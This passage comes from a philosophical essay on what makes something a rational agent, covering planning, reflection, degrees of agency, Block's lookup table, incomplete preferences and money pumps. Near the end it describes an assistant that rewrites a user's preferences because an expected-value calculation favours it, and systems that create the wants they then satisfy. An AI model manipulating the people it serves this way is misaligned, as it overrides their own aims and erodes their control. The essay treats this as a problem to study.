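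List and Pettit's conditions are easy to meet, and some philosophers would add to them. In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) imagines a bee that senses nectar and flies towards it. An obstacle blocks its way, and the bee keeps trying to get past despite plenty of evidence that it can't. O'Brien grants that the bee may have states that represent the nectar and that its flight has a purpose, but she thinks its inflexibility is a reason to doubt that it is an intentional agent.

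She then works out what the bee would need to be flexible. It would have to revise its information when it learned something new, such as that the way was blocked. It would also need a desire for the nectar, separate from its information about where the nectar is. If sensing nectar directly triggers flying, nothing can interrupt the process, but a desire can lose its force when the bee learns that it cannot currently reach the nectar. O'Brien adds that an agent must have some independence even from the desires its biology or its designer gave it. Otherwise it would be more like a place where causes meet than a source of its own behaviour.

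### Planning

In decision theory, a rational choice depends on preferences and information. Many philosophers of action think this omits something important about human beings, who also make plans. According to Roy's *Thinking before Acting* (2008), people used to see intentions as the outcome of deliberation. On the newer view, associated above all with Michael Bratman, intentions are also inputs to later deliberation and cannot be reduced to preferences and information.

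In Roy's terms, intentions filter the options, steer reasoning towards relevant means, and help with coordination. If Ruth decides on Monday to run on Thursday and a friend then suggests dinner that day, she does not weigh dinner against running afresh, because her plan has already ruled dinner out. She still needs to think about how to carry out the plan, for instance by swapping a late shift. And because her intention is settled, a colleague can arrange to meet her at the park.

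Someone with unlimited time and attention would have less need to plan ahead, since she could work out the best option afresh at every moment. She would still find it useful to settle some things in advance if other people needed to know what she was going to do. Rawls saw keeping to a plan mainly as protection against temptation. Planning theorists think it also makes everything else easier to think about.

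### Reflection

Other philosophers have sought the mark of human agency in what people can do with their own desires. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about which desires to have. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to act on that desire. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton", an addict who does not care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt held that a wanton is not a person in the full sense, but accepted that a wanton could reason extremely well about how to get the drug. His argument therefore does not show that a rational agent needs desires about desires.

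Christine Korsgaard proposes a capacity more directly linked to rationality. As Dung presents her idea in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, acting for reasons may require representing one's reasons as reasons, so that one can reflect on them and approve or reject them. When a tired dog lies down, its tiredness explains why. Ruth, tired after work, can also ask whether her tiredness is a good enough reason to skip her run, and she may decide that it isn't.

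O'Brien illustrates the same difference with a cat and a child. The cat is stalking a pigeon when a large dog approaches, and her fear makes her retreat. The child is reaching for an apple when her friend protests. She thinks it would be wrong to take the apple because it belongs to her friend, considers what to do, and decides to leave it. O'Brien supposes that the cat cannot take the dog's presence as a reason or recognise that she has more than one option. But the cat and the child can both pursue something and break off when circumstances change, so O'Brien suggests counting both as intentional agents and using the ability to recognise reasons and to decide between options to distinguish particular kinds of intentional agent.

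Philosophers interested in the moral standing of AI systems have arranged these abilities in three levels, each including the one before:

- An intentional agent can set and pursue goals by means of beliefs, desires and intentions.
- A reflective agent can also form attitudes towards its own beliefs, desires and intentions, and endorse or reject them.
- A rational agent can also consider whether its attitudes and actions are justified, and adopt principles that it treats as rules of conduct.

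If Ruth runs because she wants to be fit, she is acting as an intentional agent. If she notices that she also wants to outrun her sister, and wishes she didn't, she is being reflective. She reaches the highest level when she asks whether it is right to spend her evenings running while her parents need help, and makes it a rule to visit them first.

"Rational" has a much stricter meaning in this arrangement than in economics. Most choices discussed in decision theory, such as Ruth's choice between gambles on the ward job and the clinic, require only the lowest level. An economist could call Ruth rational because she always chooses the better gamble, while a philosopher using the three levels would ask whether she could justify her choice.

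### Accounts that come in degrees

Dung replaces the single question of whether something is an agent with five dimensions on which it can score higher or lower:

- Goal-directedness is a tendency to seek or maintain certain states in many different situations and in the face of disturbances. Dung also describes it as having preferences and sometimes acting on them.
- Autonomy is the ability to start acting without someone else's intervention and, at higher levels, to rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge.
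- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.
- Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time. It requires having learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because of what they lead to.
- Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons.

Goal-directedness is the basic dimension. Dung would not count a robot that moved at random as an agent, even if it could start by itself and knock things over, because it would not be trying to achieve anything. The other four dimensions can vary separately. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, may plan and reflect as well as anyone but have little efficacy.

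At its minimum, goal-directedness requires very little. Bacteria have it because they reliably avoid harmful substances. A thermostat arguably has it too. At a higher level, an agent keeps separate track of how valuable each outcome is and how likely each action is to produce it. It can then calculate the expected value of an action a:

V(a) = Σ p(o | a) · v(o),

where p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, v(o) is the value of that outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. It selects the action with the highest total. This has the same form as expected utility, but here it describes a process that actually takes place in the agent.

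Dung contrasts this with habit, in which the agent learns a value for the action itself from past success. Psychologists can tell the two apart by changing the value of an outcome. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and experimenters then put it off the food by making it ill after it eats. If the rat represents the food as the result of pressing, it should press less even before it gets the food again. If it acts purely from habit, it will keep pressing for a while, because nothing has yet changed the value it learned for the action.

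The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks that a system which uses a model of consequences in this way is already acting for reasons, since it represents facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals. Dung classes this as goal-directedness. He suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, and endorse or revise them as a result. He leaves open whether a simpler ability might also be enough.

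Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, list seven capacities. Joyce Chai is a computer scientist and Peter Railton a philosopher. Like Dung, they think of each agent as having a profile:

1. Representation: detecting and representing the environment, one's own state and the behaviours available.
2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals, or a way of valuing outcomes, and using one's resources to pursue them.
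3. Expectation: combining representation and goals to assign expected values to the available behaviours.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of expected value or some other criterion.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing when things do not turn out as expected, and revising one's expectations.
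7. Autonomy: doing all this more or less without outside control.

A sponge larva ranks low on the seven capacities. It cannot plan, but it can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a suitable place to settle on a reef. A grain of sand might drift along the same path, but the larva uses information and its own resources to get there. Chai and Railton say the capacities form a connected whole because together they let a system pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances.

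Rawls and Lune do not list learning, although both would probably assume it. Chai and Railton include it because acting on an expectation also tests it. If Ruth expects running to give her more energy but is only more tired after two months, she has evidence that she was wrong about running or about how much of it she needs. An agent that could not learn would keep following its first model of the world however badly things went. Chai and Railton reserve self-reflection, logical reasoning and the ability to regulate oneself by norms for more sophisticated forms of agency.

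When agency has several dimensions, it may be impossible to say which of two systems has more of it. Dung holds that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A chess program may plan further ahead than a cat, but the cat does better on autonomy and efficacy. Neither then has more agency overall, so it is more useful to compare them on each dimension.

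### What the accounts have in common

The accounts make the following demands on an agent's ability to rank outcomes, foresee consequences, plan and assess itself:

| Account | Ranking of outcomes | Model of consequences | Planning | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Implied by knowing one's interests | Yes, for practices | Keeping to a chosen course | Knowing one's own interests |
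| Lune | Yes, for states of affairs and practices | Yes | Only through practices | Discovering one's preferences |
| List and Pettit | A single goal is enough | Beliefs about how things are | No | No |
| O’Brien | Desires, but no stated ranking | Enough to respond to obstacles | No | Only for some kinds of agent |
| Bratman | Yes, as in decision theory | Yes, as in decision theory | Yes | Not separately |
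| Frankfurt and Korsgaard | Not separately | Not separately | No | Yes |
| The three levels | Desires, from the lowest level | Beliefs, from the lowest level | Intentions, from the lowest level | At the upper two levels |
| Dung | Yes, even at the minimum | At higher levels of goal-directedness | Yes, as a matter of degree | For acting for reasons |
| Chai and Railton | Goals or a way of valuing outcomes | Yes | Yes | Self-monitoring |

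Most of the accounts require an agent to rank outcomes, but the ranking can be very rough. The robot with the bottles needs only two ranks, upright and fallen. Chai and Railton's agents come closer to having a utility function, because they assign a number to each available behaviour, which puts them all in a complete and transitive order. But none of the lists of conditions includes completeness or transitivity. Ruth could satisfy Lune's four conditions even if she had never worked out how she ranks swimming against cycling.

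A defender of the preference-satisfaction account might answer that we can credit an agent with preferences only if they are coherent. The strength of this answer depends on what it takes to have beliefs and desires. A reader commenting on Shea's *Representation and Agency* (2026) points out that if we ascribe beliefs and desires because they make sense of a pattern of behaviour, they must be somewhat coherent, since jumbled behaviour would give us no basis for ascribing them. But if each belief or desire is an inner state with its own content, nothing guarantees that they will fit together, and coherence would have to be a further requirement.

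The ability to foresee consequences has the best claim to be necessary after the ability to rank outcomes. An agent that ranked outcomes but did not know how any of them came about could not use its ranking to choose what to do. It is harder to show that every rational agent must be able to plan far ahead or assess its own desires. O'Brien's cat avoids the dog without either ability, and Frankfurt's wanton reasons well about means. Whether to require these abilities depends partly on what the definition is for. Rawls wanted people who could keep an agreement, so he had to include the ability to resist temptation. List wanted a category that would include firms as well as people.

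The accounts also differ over what it means when an agent fails. On the preference-satisfaction account, an agent fails to be rational whenever she chooses something she prefers less than another option. O'Brien notes that we still think of people with compulsions as intentional agents, though they may repeat an action as inflexibly as the bee does. She concludes that an agent must have the capacity for flexible behaviour but need not always exercise it. Rawls similarly says that rational people "can" keep to a course and resist temptation. His condition on envy is different, because someone who is miserable about her neighbours' success does not meet it even if she is able to get over her misery.

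Repeated failure counts more strongly against an agent's having a goal if we ascribe goals because they help us predict behaviour, as Dung does at the lowest level of goal-directedness. If a system hardly ever moved towards a goal, ascribing that goal to it would not help us predict its behaviour, so we would have no reason to do so. If a capacity instead consists in how an agent is organised internally, the agent could keep it through a long run of failures, for instance while exhausted or drunk. Ruth gave in to one flattering recruiter when she signed with the cruise line, but she may still have been able to resist. If she also gave in to the next twenty, when she was rested and had time to think, we would have good evidence that she lacked this ability, though she could still rank the jobs and foresee what each would be like.

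## Is satisfying preferences enough to make something a rational agent?

The preference-satisfaction account requires none of the abilities in these lists, only coherent preferences and choices that satisfy them. Critics have replied that some things seem to meet this condition without being rational agents, such as a falling stone or a long table of ready-made answers. The strength of these objections depends partly on whether preferences are patterns of choice (the behavioural reading) or states of mind (the mental reading).

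### The falling stone

Someone throws a stone off a bridge and it lands in the river. Call the exact path it takes h*, and define a utility function on all the paths it might have taken:

u(h) = 1 if h = h*, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

This function gives a complete and transitive ranking of the paths, and the stone took the path that ranks highest. One can write a function like this for anything, including a broken thermostat or Ruth, the nurse who signed with the cruise line against her own judgement. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses a version that also covers situations that never arise. For any rule of behaviour, it defines a reward of 1 for doing what the rule prescribes and 0 for doing anything else. Whatever follows the rule then gets the highest possible reward in every situation.

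If everything maximises some utility function, the definition does not distinguish agents from stones, and no agent can fail to meet it. Sugden describes a similar problem with some economists' view that rationality is only consistency. Choices are consistent only relative to a theory that predicts them, and every theory of choice looks for some pattern. On this view, anyone who behaves as the theory predicts is rational, so "rational-choice theory" is a tautology.

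One reply draws on Dennett's intentional stance, which is meant to predict behaviour. The function u can't do that, because nobody can write it down until the stone has landed. If we say instead that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other route, and Newton's laws already predict the parabola.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. An observer watches a system that receives inputs and produces outputs, and she considers two families of description. A device is a rule that leads directly from what the system has received and done so far to its next output. An agent is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Let D be the probability that the device descriptions, taken together, give to the observed behaviour, and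 let G be the probability that the agent descriptions give to it. If the observer starts out thinking the two families equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal and sometimes made mistakes. Converted into odds, some of their results were:

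| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The triangle that took 66 steps still counts as an agent because the blue balloon was hard to reach, and a simple reactive rule would probably not have reached it. So this test allows an agent to pursue its goal badly, unlike the definition with the function u. The general version of the test also gives a goal less weight the longer its description is, which counts against u. Describing the stone's exact path as a goal would require including the physics that already predicts the path, so the goal would make the description longer without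 making it more accurate.

The answer does depend on the observer, however. In one run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If the observer allowed for changes of goal, the agent description was far better, but if she assumed a single goal, the device description was better. The starting weights matter too. Suppose she counts every computer program as a possible device and gives more weight to shorter ones. Programs that pursue goals are then among the devices, so the agent family can never win by more than a fixed margin. If she also gives less weight to slow programs, there is a risk that everything will look like an agent, and Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising goals more heavily to compensate. They accept that the result is a subjective probability. (A causal definition from Kenton and colleagues, which *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts,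 asks instead whether a system would change its behaviour if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently.)

The thermostat remains a borderline case. According to Orseau and colleagues, Dennett considers it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. "Heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of what it does.

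This reply excludes the stone only by adding a condition to the behavioural reading. The preferences that fit a system's behaviour must also predict that behaviour better than a mechanical description would. On the mental reading, a stone has no preferences to satisfy because it has no states of mind. But if we ascribe states of mind only because they help us predict behaviour, the mental reading needs a similar test.

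### Preferences or mistakes?

Even when something clearly is an agent, its behaviour may not show what it prefers. Ruth signed with the cruise line after a recruiter flattered her. Each of these descriptions fits what she did:

| Her preferences | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Ship, then clinic, then ward | She takes what she ranks highest |
| Ward, then clinic, then ship | She takes what she ranks lowest |
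| None | She signs with whoever rang last |
| Ward, then clinic, then ship | She takes what she ranks highest, unless someone flatters her |

Most people who know Ruth would choose the last description, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that they could not have inferred it from her behaviour alone. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her behaviour in every possible situation is then π = p(R). One possible planner ignores R and always produces π, so her behaviour is compatible with any preferences.

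Watching Ruth for longer would not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Suppose he sees that she always picks the ward when nobody flatters her. He may conclude either that flattery makes her choose badly, or that she likes to please people who flatter her and chooses well given that preference.

It is natural to reply that we should prefer the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any planner p, they define an opposite planner −p by the rule (−p)(R) = p(−R), where −R reverses everything the person wants. Then

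(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Whenever a description of what an agent wants and how she pursues it fits her behavior, another fits equally well in which she wants the exact opposite and pursues it in the opposite way. Written as a program, the second description is hardly longer than the first, since it only adds two minus signs.

Some very simple descriptions also fit her behaviour, such as one in which she wants nothing and merely behaves as she does. Any adequate description lets us work out her behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, and this one is hardly more complex. A realistic description has to contain more. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of her biases would have to include how strong such effects are for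 her. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of the argument with examples and call it a conjecture. They also point out that program length depends on the programming language, so the realistic description could be the shortest in a contrived language.

People still judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to normative assumptions, their term for shared beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as choosing reasonably well. One such assumption could be that flattery tends to lead people astray. An observer who makes these assumptions can learn a great deal from behaviour, but he did not get the assumptions from that behaviour.

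He could also look inside the agent. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only four tens would beat. She calls, matching Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that four tens are unlikely. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and have judged from his confident play that he has the four tens. The call is the same in both cases, but we could tell them apart if we could read her reasoning like a computer program and knew what each part of the program stood for.

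Alice has a definite preference on the mental reading, even if nobody at the table can tell what it is. The difficulty is then in finding out what she prefers, which doesn't affect the definition of a rational agent. On the behavioural reading, no further fact about Alice settles what she prefers. A behaviourist can only stipulate an answer, as the economist did in saying that Ruth must have preferred the ship.

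### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a system that behaves perfectly but produces its behaviour in a way that casts doubt on its intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason. He considered the view that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types to it. He imagined programmers who list every conversation that a person could type in an hour and in which one side's replies are all sensible. Their machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When the person types another, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on.

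The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant moves are no evidence of his own brilliance.

We can build a similar machine for choices. Ruth's three jobs have utilities of 1 for the ward, 0.7 for the clinic and 0 for the ship. If probabilities are in whole percentages, there are 5,151 possible gambles between these jobs and about 13 million pairs of gambles. A programmer works out which gamble in each pair has the higher expected utility and writes the answers in a table, which would easily fit on a phone. A machine that looks up its answers in this table will choose coherently from every pair.

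This machine undermines the defence that coherent choice over so many gambles already requires an agent to compare outcomes, because the programmer compared them before anyone offered the machine a choice. Orseau and colleagues' test doesn't obviously exclude the machine either, since three utilities and one rule are enough to predict all 13 million answers. They give a similar example from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. It contains a network that can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a long list of numbers, whereas the description "it wants to win" is very simple.

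The table is also a problem for some versions of the capacity account. Block wrote of a capacity to reply sensibly rather than a disposition, because a paralysed person may keep the capacity without being disposed to reply. His machine has this capacity, even for remarks that nobody will ever make. If having a capacity depends only on which outputs would follow which inputs, the table of gambles has the capacity to rank outcomes. Anyone who denies this has to add a requirement about how an agent arrives at its ranking.

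Block considers several replies. One is that his machine is impossible, since a rough estimate gives 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that a claim about what intelligence is must hold in every possible case, including cases that nobody could build. (The table of gambles is small enough to avoid this reply, although one might doubt that choosing between gambles on three jobs is enough to make anything a rational agent.) Another reply is that the machine works only because the test has a time limit. Block points out that people have limits too, since no human could pass a five-hundred-year test.

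Another reply changes the definition so that a system must give sensible answers without a search that grows explosively as the task gets longer. Block thinks this concedes his point, because the new condition concerns what happens inside the system. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If that is right, passing a good enough test of behaviour could still be sufficient for intelligence.

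Block thinks a being can be intelligent without working as humans do. He imagines Martians who behave like us and make good films, but whose minds work on quite different principles, and he says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument excludes only some ways of producing behaviour, such as looking up answers that someone else has prepared.

Block's case is an objection to the behavioural reading of preferences. If preferences are instead states of mind, the table's perfect choices do not show that it has any. But this leaves open what evaluating a job involves that looking up an answer does not, and the axioms do not specify it.

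### Do the aims matter?

A mind with real preferences may still pursue something worthless, or have aims that the usual theory describes badly. In *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Sen (1977) objected to economic models that portray people as egoists who always try to maximise their own utility, except when they are inconsistent. He wanted to leave room for commitment, in which people act from a sense of obligation.

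One reply is that the preference-satisfaction account does not assume egoism, since Ruth can rank the ward first out of duty to her parents. Sen was mainly criticising the assumption that people pursue their self-interest in every act. He saw little merit in arguing about the proper definition of rationality, and wrote in *Rational Fools* that his criticisms did not depend on it. But if any motive can count as a preference, the claim that people maximise their utility may mean only that their choices are consistent. The abstract of *Rational Fools* makes this point about what Sen called "definitional egoism".

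Sen later argued that we cannot identify consistency by looking at choices alone. Suppose a guest at dinner sees one apple left in the basket and takes nothing. On another evening there are two apples, and she takes one. She has violated the weak axiom of revealed preference, because she reversed her choice between an apple and nothing when both options were still available. But she may think it rude to take the last apple. In an earlier example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner chooses chicken over steak, but switches to steak on learning that the restaurant also serves frog's legs. He may reason that a kitchen that can cook frog's legs can also cook a steak well.

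Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* draws on his work to examine the claim that the anomalies behavioural economists find in experiments are departures from rationality.

Hudík points out in *When x Becomes x′* that the guest's choices conflict with maximising only if her options are the same on both evenings. We could describe the options more finely, as Jack did with his circular preferences, and say that on the first evening she declined the last apple and on the second she took one of two. This removes the conflict, but Sugden shows that such descriptions do not fit Savage's theory. To measure utilities, Savage has to be able to offer a choice between any two acts,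 so the description of an outcome cannot mention what else was available. Nobody can offer the guest a choice between taking the last apple and taking one of two apples, because the basket contains either one apple or two. As in Jack's case, we also need a view about which differences between outcomes matter, and here that view comes from knowing something about manners.

This argument applies to the behavioural reading, which was meant to use only choices. On the mental reading, we can already refer to the guest's values and the diner's beliefs about the kitchen.

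One objection to both readings is that coherent preferences can be for pointless things. Wright and Sparks (2023) develop this objection in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, in response to Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook that defined an ideal rational agent. Russell has since criticised building machines to pursue fixed objectives, because designers find it hard to avoid mistakes like the one with the vacuum-cleaning robot. He proposes that machines should pursue human objectives and remain uncertain what those are, so that they have an incentive to ask us first.

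Wright and Sparks think this is an improvement but does not go far enough, since people sometimes want things that are not good. They think a machine should also be able to assess which ends are worth pursuing, by responding to the reasons for and against them. On their view, a machine that efficiently pursues pointless ends is not really intelligent, however well it satisfies anyone's preferences. Their standard is less demanding than that of Immanuel Kant, who thought that reason alone could move people to act, on principles they could will as laws for every rational agent. Wright and Sparks think machines may never have the freedom this requires.

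A follower of Hume would reply that there are no reasons of this kind for someone's ultimate ends. A more modest reply is that Wright and Sparks are using "intelligent" as praise. We can call someone who spends her life counting blades of grass a rational agent and still think she is wasting her time. This reply seems right about which agents count as rational, so it limits what the complaint proves. The complaint is stronger against anyone who also treats the account as a complete standard for evaluating agents, because the grass-counter would then have no fault.

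Agents can also satisfy their preferences by changing them to fit their situation. Suppose Ruth is miserable on the ship and still wishes she were on the ward. If she takes a drug that makes her prefer the ship, her preferences are satisfied at once.

On the preference-satisfaction account, whether Ruth should take the drug depends on the preferences she has when she chooses. If all she wants is to work on the ward, the drug does nothing to bring that about. But if she most wants to be content, and the drug is the surest way to become so, she should take it.

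The temptation can be greater for someone who acts on her behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an assistant that tries to maximise what a person wants and is able to alter her. Suppose that, by Ruth's original preferences, the best she could do for herself is worth 10. The assistant could give her new preferences that are very easy to satisfy, and her altered behaviour would be worth 9.8 by the old preferences and 50 by the new ones. If the assistant thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the new preferences are what she really wanted all along, the expected value of altering her is

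0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 9.8 ≈ 10.2,

so it alters her. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, has a related worry about systems that recommend and persuade. They can become very good at satisfying wants that they helped to create, so the fact that people choose what such a system offers is poor evidence that it is good for them.

An observer who sees only Ruth's later choices will find them coherent, and may never learn that she wanted anything else. On the mental reading, we can at least say that her preferences changed and that she once ranked the ward first. But coherence gives no reason to favour the earlier ranking over the later one. Anyone who thinks Ruth has lost something must appeal to the value of the work she gave up, or to how she stopped wanting it.

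## Can an agent be rational without a complete and consistent ordering?

Ruth's brother Tom is choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. He has talked to people in both professions, understands what each life would involve, and can make a plan and keep to it. But he doesn't prefer either career, and he doesn't think they are equally good. His ordering is therefore incomplete, which is a fault on the preference-satisfaction account, because a rational agent can rank any two alternatives. Yet Tom is plainly an agent, which is less obvious of a lookup table like Block's, even though its ordering can be perfect.

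### The small-improvement argument

It is tempting to say that Tom is simply indifferent. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang (no relation to our nurse) used small improvements to test claims like this. Suppose law firms raise their pay by £500 a year. Tom prefers law with the raise (L+) to law without it (L). If he had been indifferent between law and the clarinet (C), the raise should have settled the matter, because

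L+ ≻ L and L ∼ C together imply L+ ≻ C

by transitivity. This is what happens when someone is indifferent between two piles of ten £1 coins. Add a coin to one pile and she prefers it. But Tom hears about the £500 and is as undecided as before. So he prefers neither career, and he wasn't indifferent between them either. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this a preferential gap and writes it L ∥ C. It means that neither L ≽ C nor C ≽ L, which is exactly what completeness rules out.

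Raz treated this insensitivity to small improvements as a mark of incommensurability, the absence of any common measure. Chang has argued that such options can instead be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. If she is right, Tom can compare the careers, but no utility function can represent his comparison, because one number is always greater than, less than or equal to another.

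Tom may not have thought hard enough about the choice. Gustafsson, who defends completeness, agrees that this would not be a gap in Tom's preferences. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options a certain way if one compared them. Similarly, a calculator can work out a sum it has not stored. Tom has a gap only if he would still have no ranking after comparing the careers. It may also be indeterminate which career he prefers, just as a cloud may have no exact edge. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) treats incompleteness and indeterminacy as the two standard interpretations of the choice between law and the clarinet.

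An economist might reply that Tom has to do something with his life, and that whatever he chooses is what he prefers. *Reasons, Rationality and Preferences* (Yasgur, 2011) sets out the economist Michael Mandler's argument about this defence. We can always force a choice by threatening Tom with something much worse if he refuses to pick. If choices are preferences, his preferences are then complete, but they may not be transitive. On Monday Tom might choose the clarinet over law with the raise, and on Tuesday choose law without the raise over the clarinet. He would always choose law with the raise over law without it, so his choices go in a circle.

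Mandler thinks this problem is general. The best argument for completeness relies on interpreting preferences as choices, while the best argument for transitivity, the money pump, relies on interpreting them as judgements about one's own welfare. Neither interpretation supports both axioms. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) make the related point that someone who has to choose between options she can't compare may pick at random and later reverse her choice, so she will look irrational to anyone inferring her preferences from her choices.

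### The self-torturer

In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who has no trouble comparing his options but whose preferences run in a circle. The puzzle goes as follows:

1. The man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000.
2. Each week he may try out different settings and compare them. He must then either leave the dial where it was or advance it by one. He can never turn it back.
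3. Each advance earns him $10,000, and raises the current by so little that he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next.
4. At setting 0 he therefore prefers to move to 1, at 1 he prefers to move to 2, and so on up to 1,000.
5. At the highest settings he is in agony. He would gladly return all the money to be back at 0.

If he advances every week, he reaches the top after about nineteen years with $10 million and a ruined life. Writing s₀ for setting 0 with no money, s₁ for setting 1 with $10,000, and so on, his preferences are

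s₁ ≻ s₀, s₂ ≻ s₁, …, s₁₀₀₀ ≻ s₉₉₉, but s₀ ≻ s₁₀₀₀.

Perhaps he misjudged some of the individual steps. Suppose we could measure the harm of each step in dollars. He would pay more than $10 million to undo all 1,000 steps, so they cost him more than $10,000 each on average, and at least one of them was a bad bargain. But this calculation works only if harms too small to feel add up on a single scale. A defender of the man can deny that they do, because what is bad about pain is how it feels, and no two neighbouring settings feel different.

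The defence is weaker than it looks, because the man can also compare settings that are further apart. If setting 40 feels the same as 0 but setting 41 does not, he can tell 40 from 41 even though he can't feel the difference between them. But he might reasonably take $10,000 for a difference he can detect only indirectly, and his preferences would still be circular.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou concludes that preferences like his can be reasonable. The man cares about money and about living without serious pain, and each of his preferences makes sense given those concerns. But it would be unreasonable to follow them one at a time into a life he finds terrible. Quinn advised choosing a sensible stopping point at the start and keeping to it, even though one more step will look attractive when the man gets there. Ruth faced a similar problem when she treated each evening's run as a separate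 decision. Both need to see a long series of choices as one course of action and stick to it.

Gustafsson dismisses the puzzle in a note, because he thinks money pumps show that cyclic preferences are irrational. The self-torturer could be pumped if, when he reached 1,000, someone offered to return him to 0 for everything he had earned plus one dollar. He would accept and end up back at 0, a dollar poorer, after nineteen bad years. Quinn's plan would protect him, but Gustafsson objects to keeping the plan once the man prefers to take another step, arguing that it then no longer serves his ends. So anyone who calls the self-torturer rational has to accept that it can be rational to act against one's preference at the moment of choice. Quinn accepted this, but it is a large departure from the usual theory.

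### Money pumps for people with gaps

Tom's gap does not require anything so drastic, but a dealer may be able to exploit gaps too. Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, gives an example with a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose Ruth owns the egg, a dealer has found the album, and she has a gap between them that a dollar either way does not close. The dealer makes two offers, and she knows about both in advance:

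| Offer | What Ruth has if she accepts |
|---|---|
| The album for the egg | The album |
| The egg for the album and $1 | The egg, and $1 less than she started with |

She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so her preferences don't rule out the first exchange. She also doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so she might accept the second offer as well. She would then have paid a dollar for an egg she could have kept for nothing.

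Chang suggested this pump in 1997. Unlike the stamp collector, who preferred every trade she made, Ruth could refuse either offer without going against her preferences. The pump is a poor way to make money, because she may well keep the album. Gustafsson also thinks she can avoid the loss by being careful. She prefers neither the album nor the cheaper egg to the egg she already has, and the cheaper egg is worse. The first exchange could therefore lead to something worse but not to anything she prefers, so she should refuse it.

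He then turns this caution against her. In his next pump, the dealer makes up to four offers and stops as soon as she accepts one:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps the egg and pays $1 | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | She keeps the egg and pays $2 | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | She swaps the egg for the album | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | She swaps the egg for the album and pays $1 | She keeps the egg and pays nothing |

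Ruth reasons backwards from offer 4. There she might accept or refuse, since she has a gap between the egg and the album minus a dollar. So she should accept offer 3, because refusing might lead her to pay a dollar for an album she can now have for nothing, and she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. At offer 2 she is in effect choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, so again she might do either. Refusing offer 1 might therefore lead her to pay $2 for the egg, and it cannot lead to anything she prefers to paying $1, so she pays the $1. Careful reasoning has led her to lose money, when she could have kept the egg for nothing by refusing every offer.

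The argument depends on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the options still available, not on what the agent could have had earlier. At offer 4, for instance, it should not matter to Ruth that she has just turned down the album for nothing.

### Refusing what is worse than something passed up

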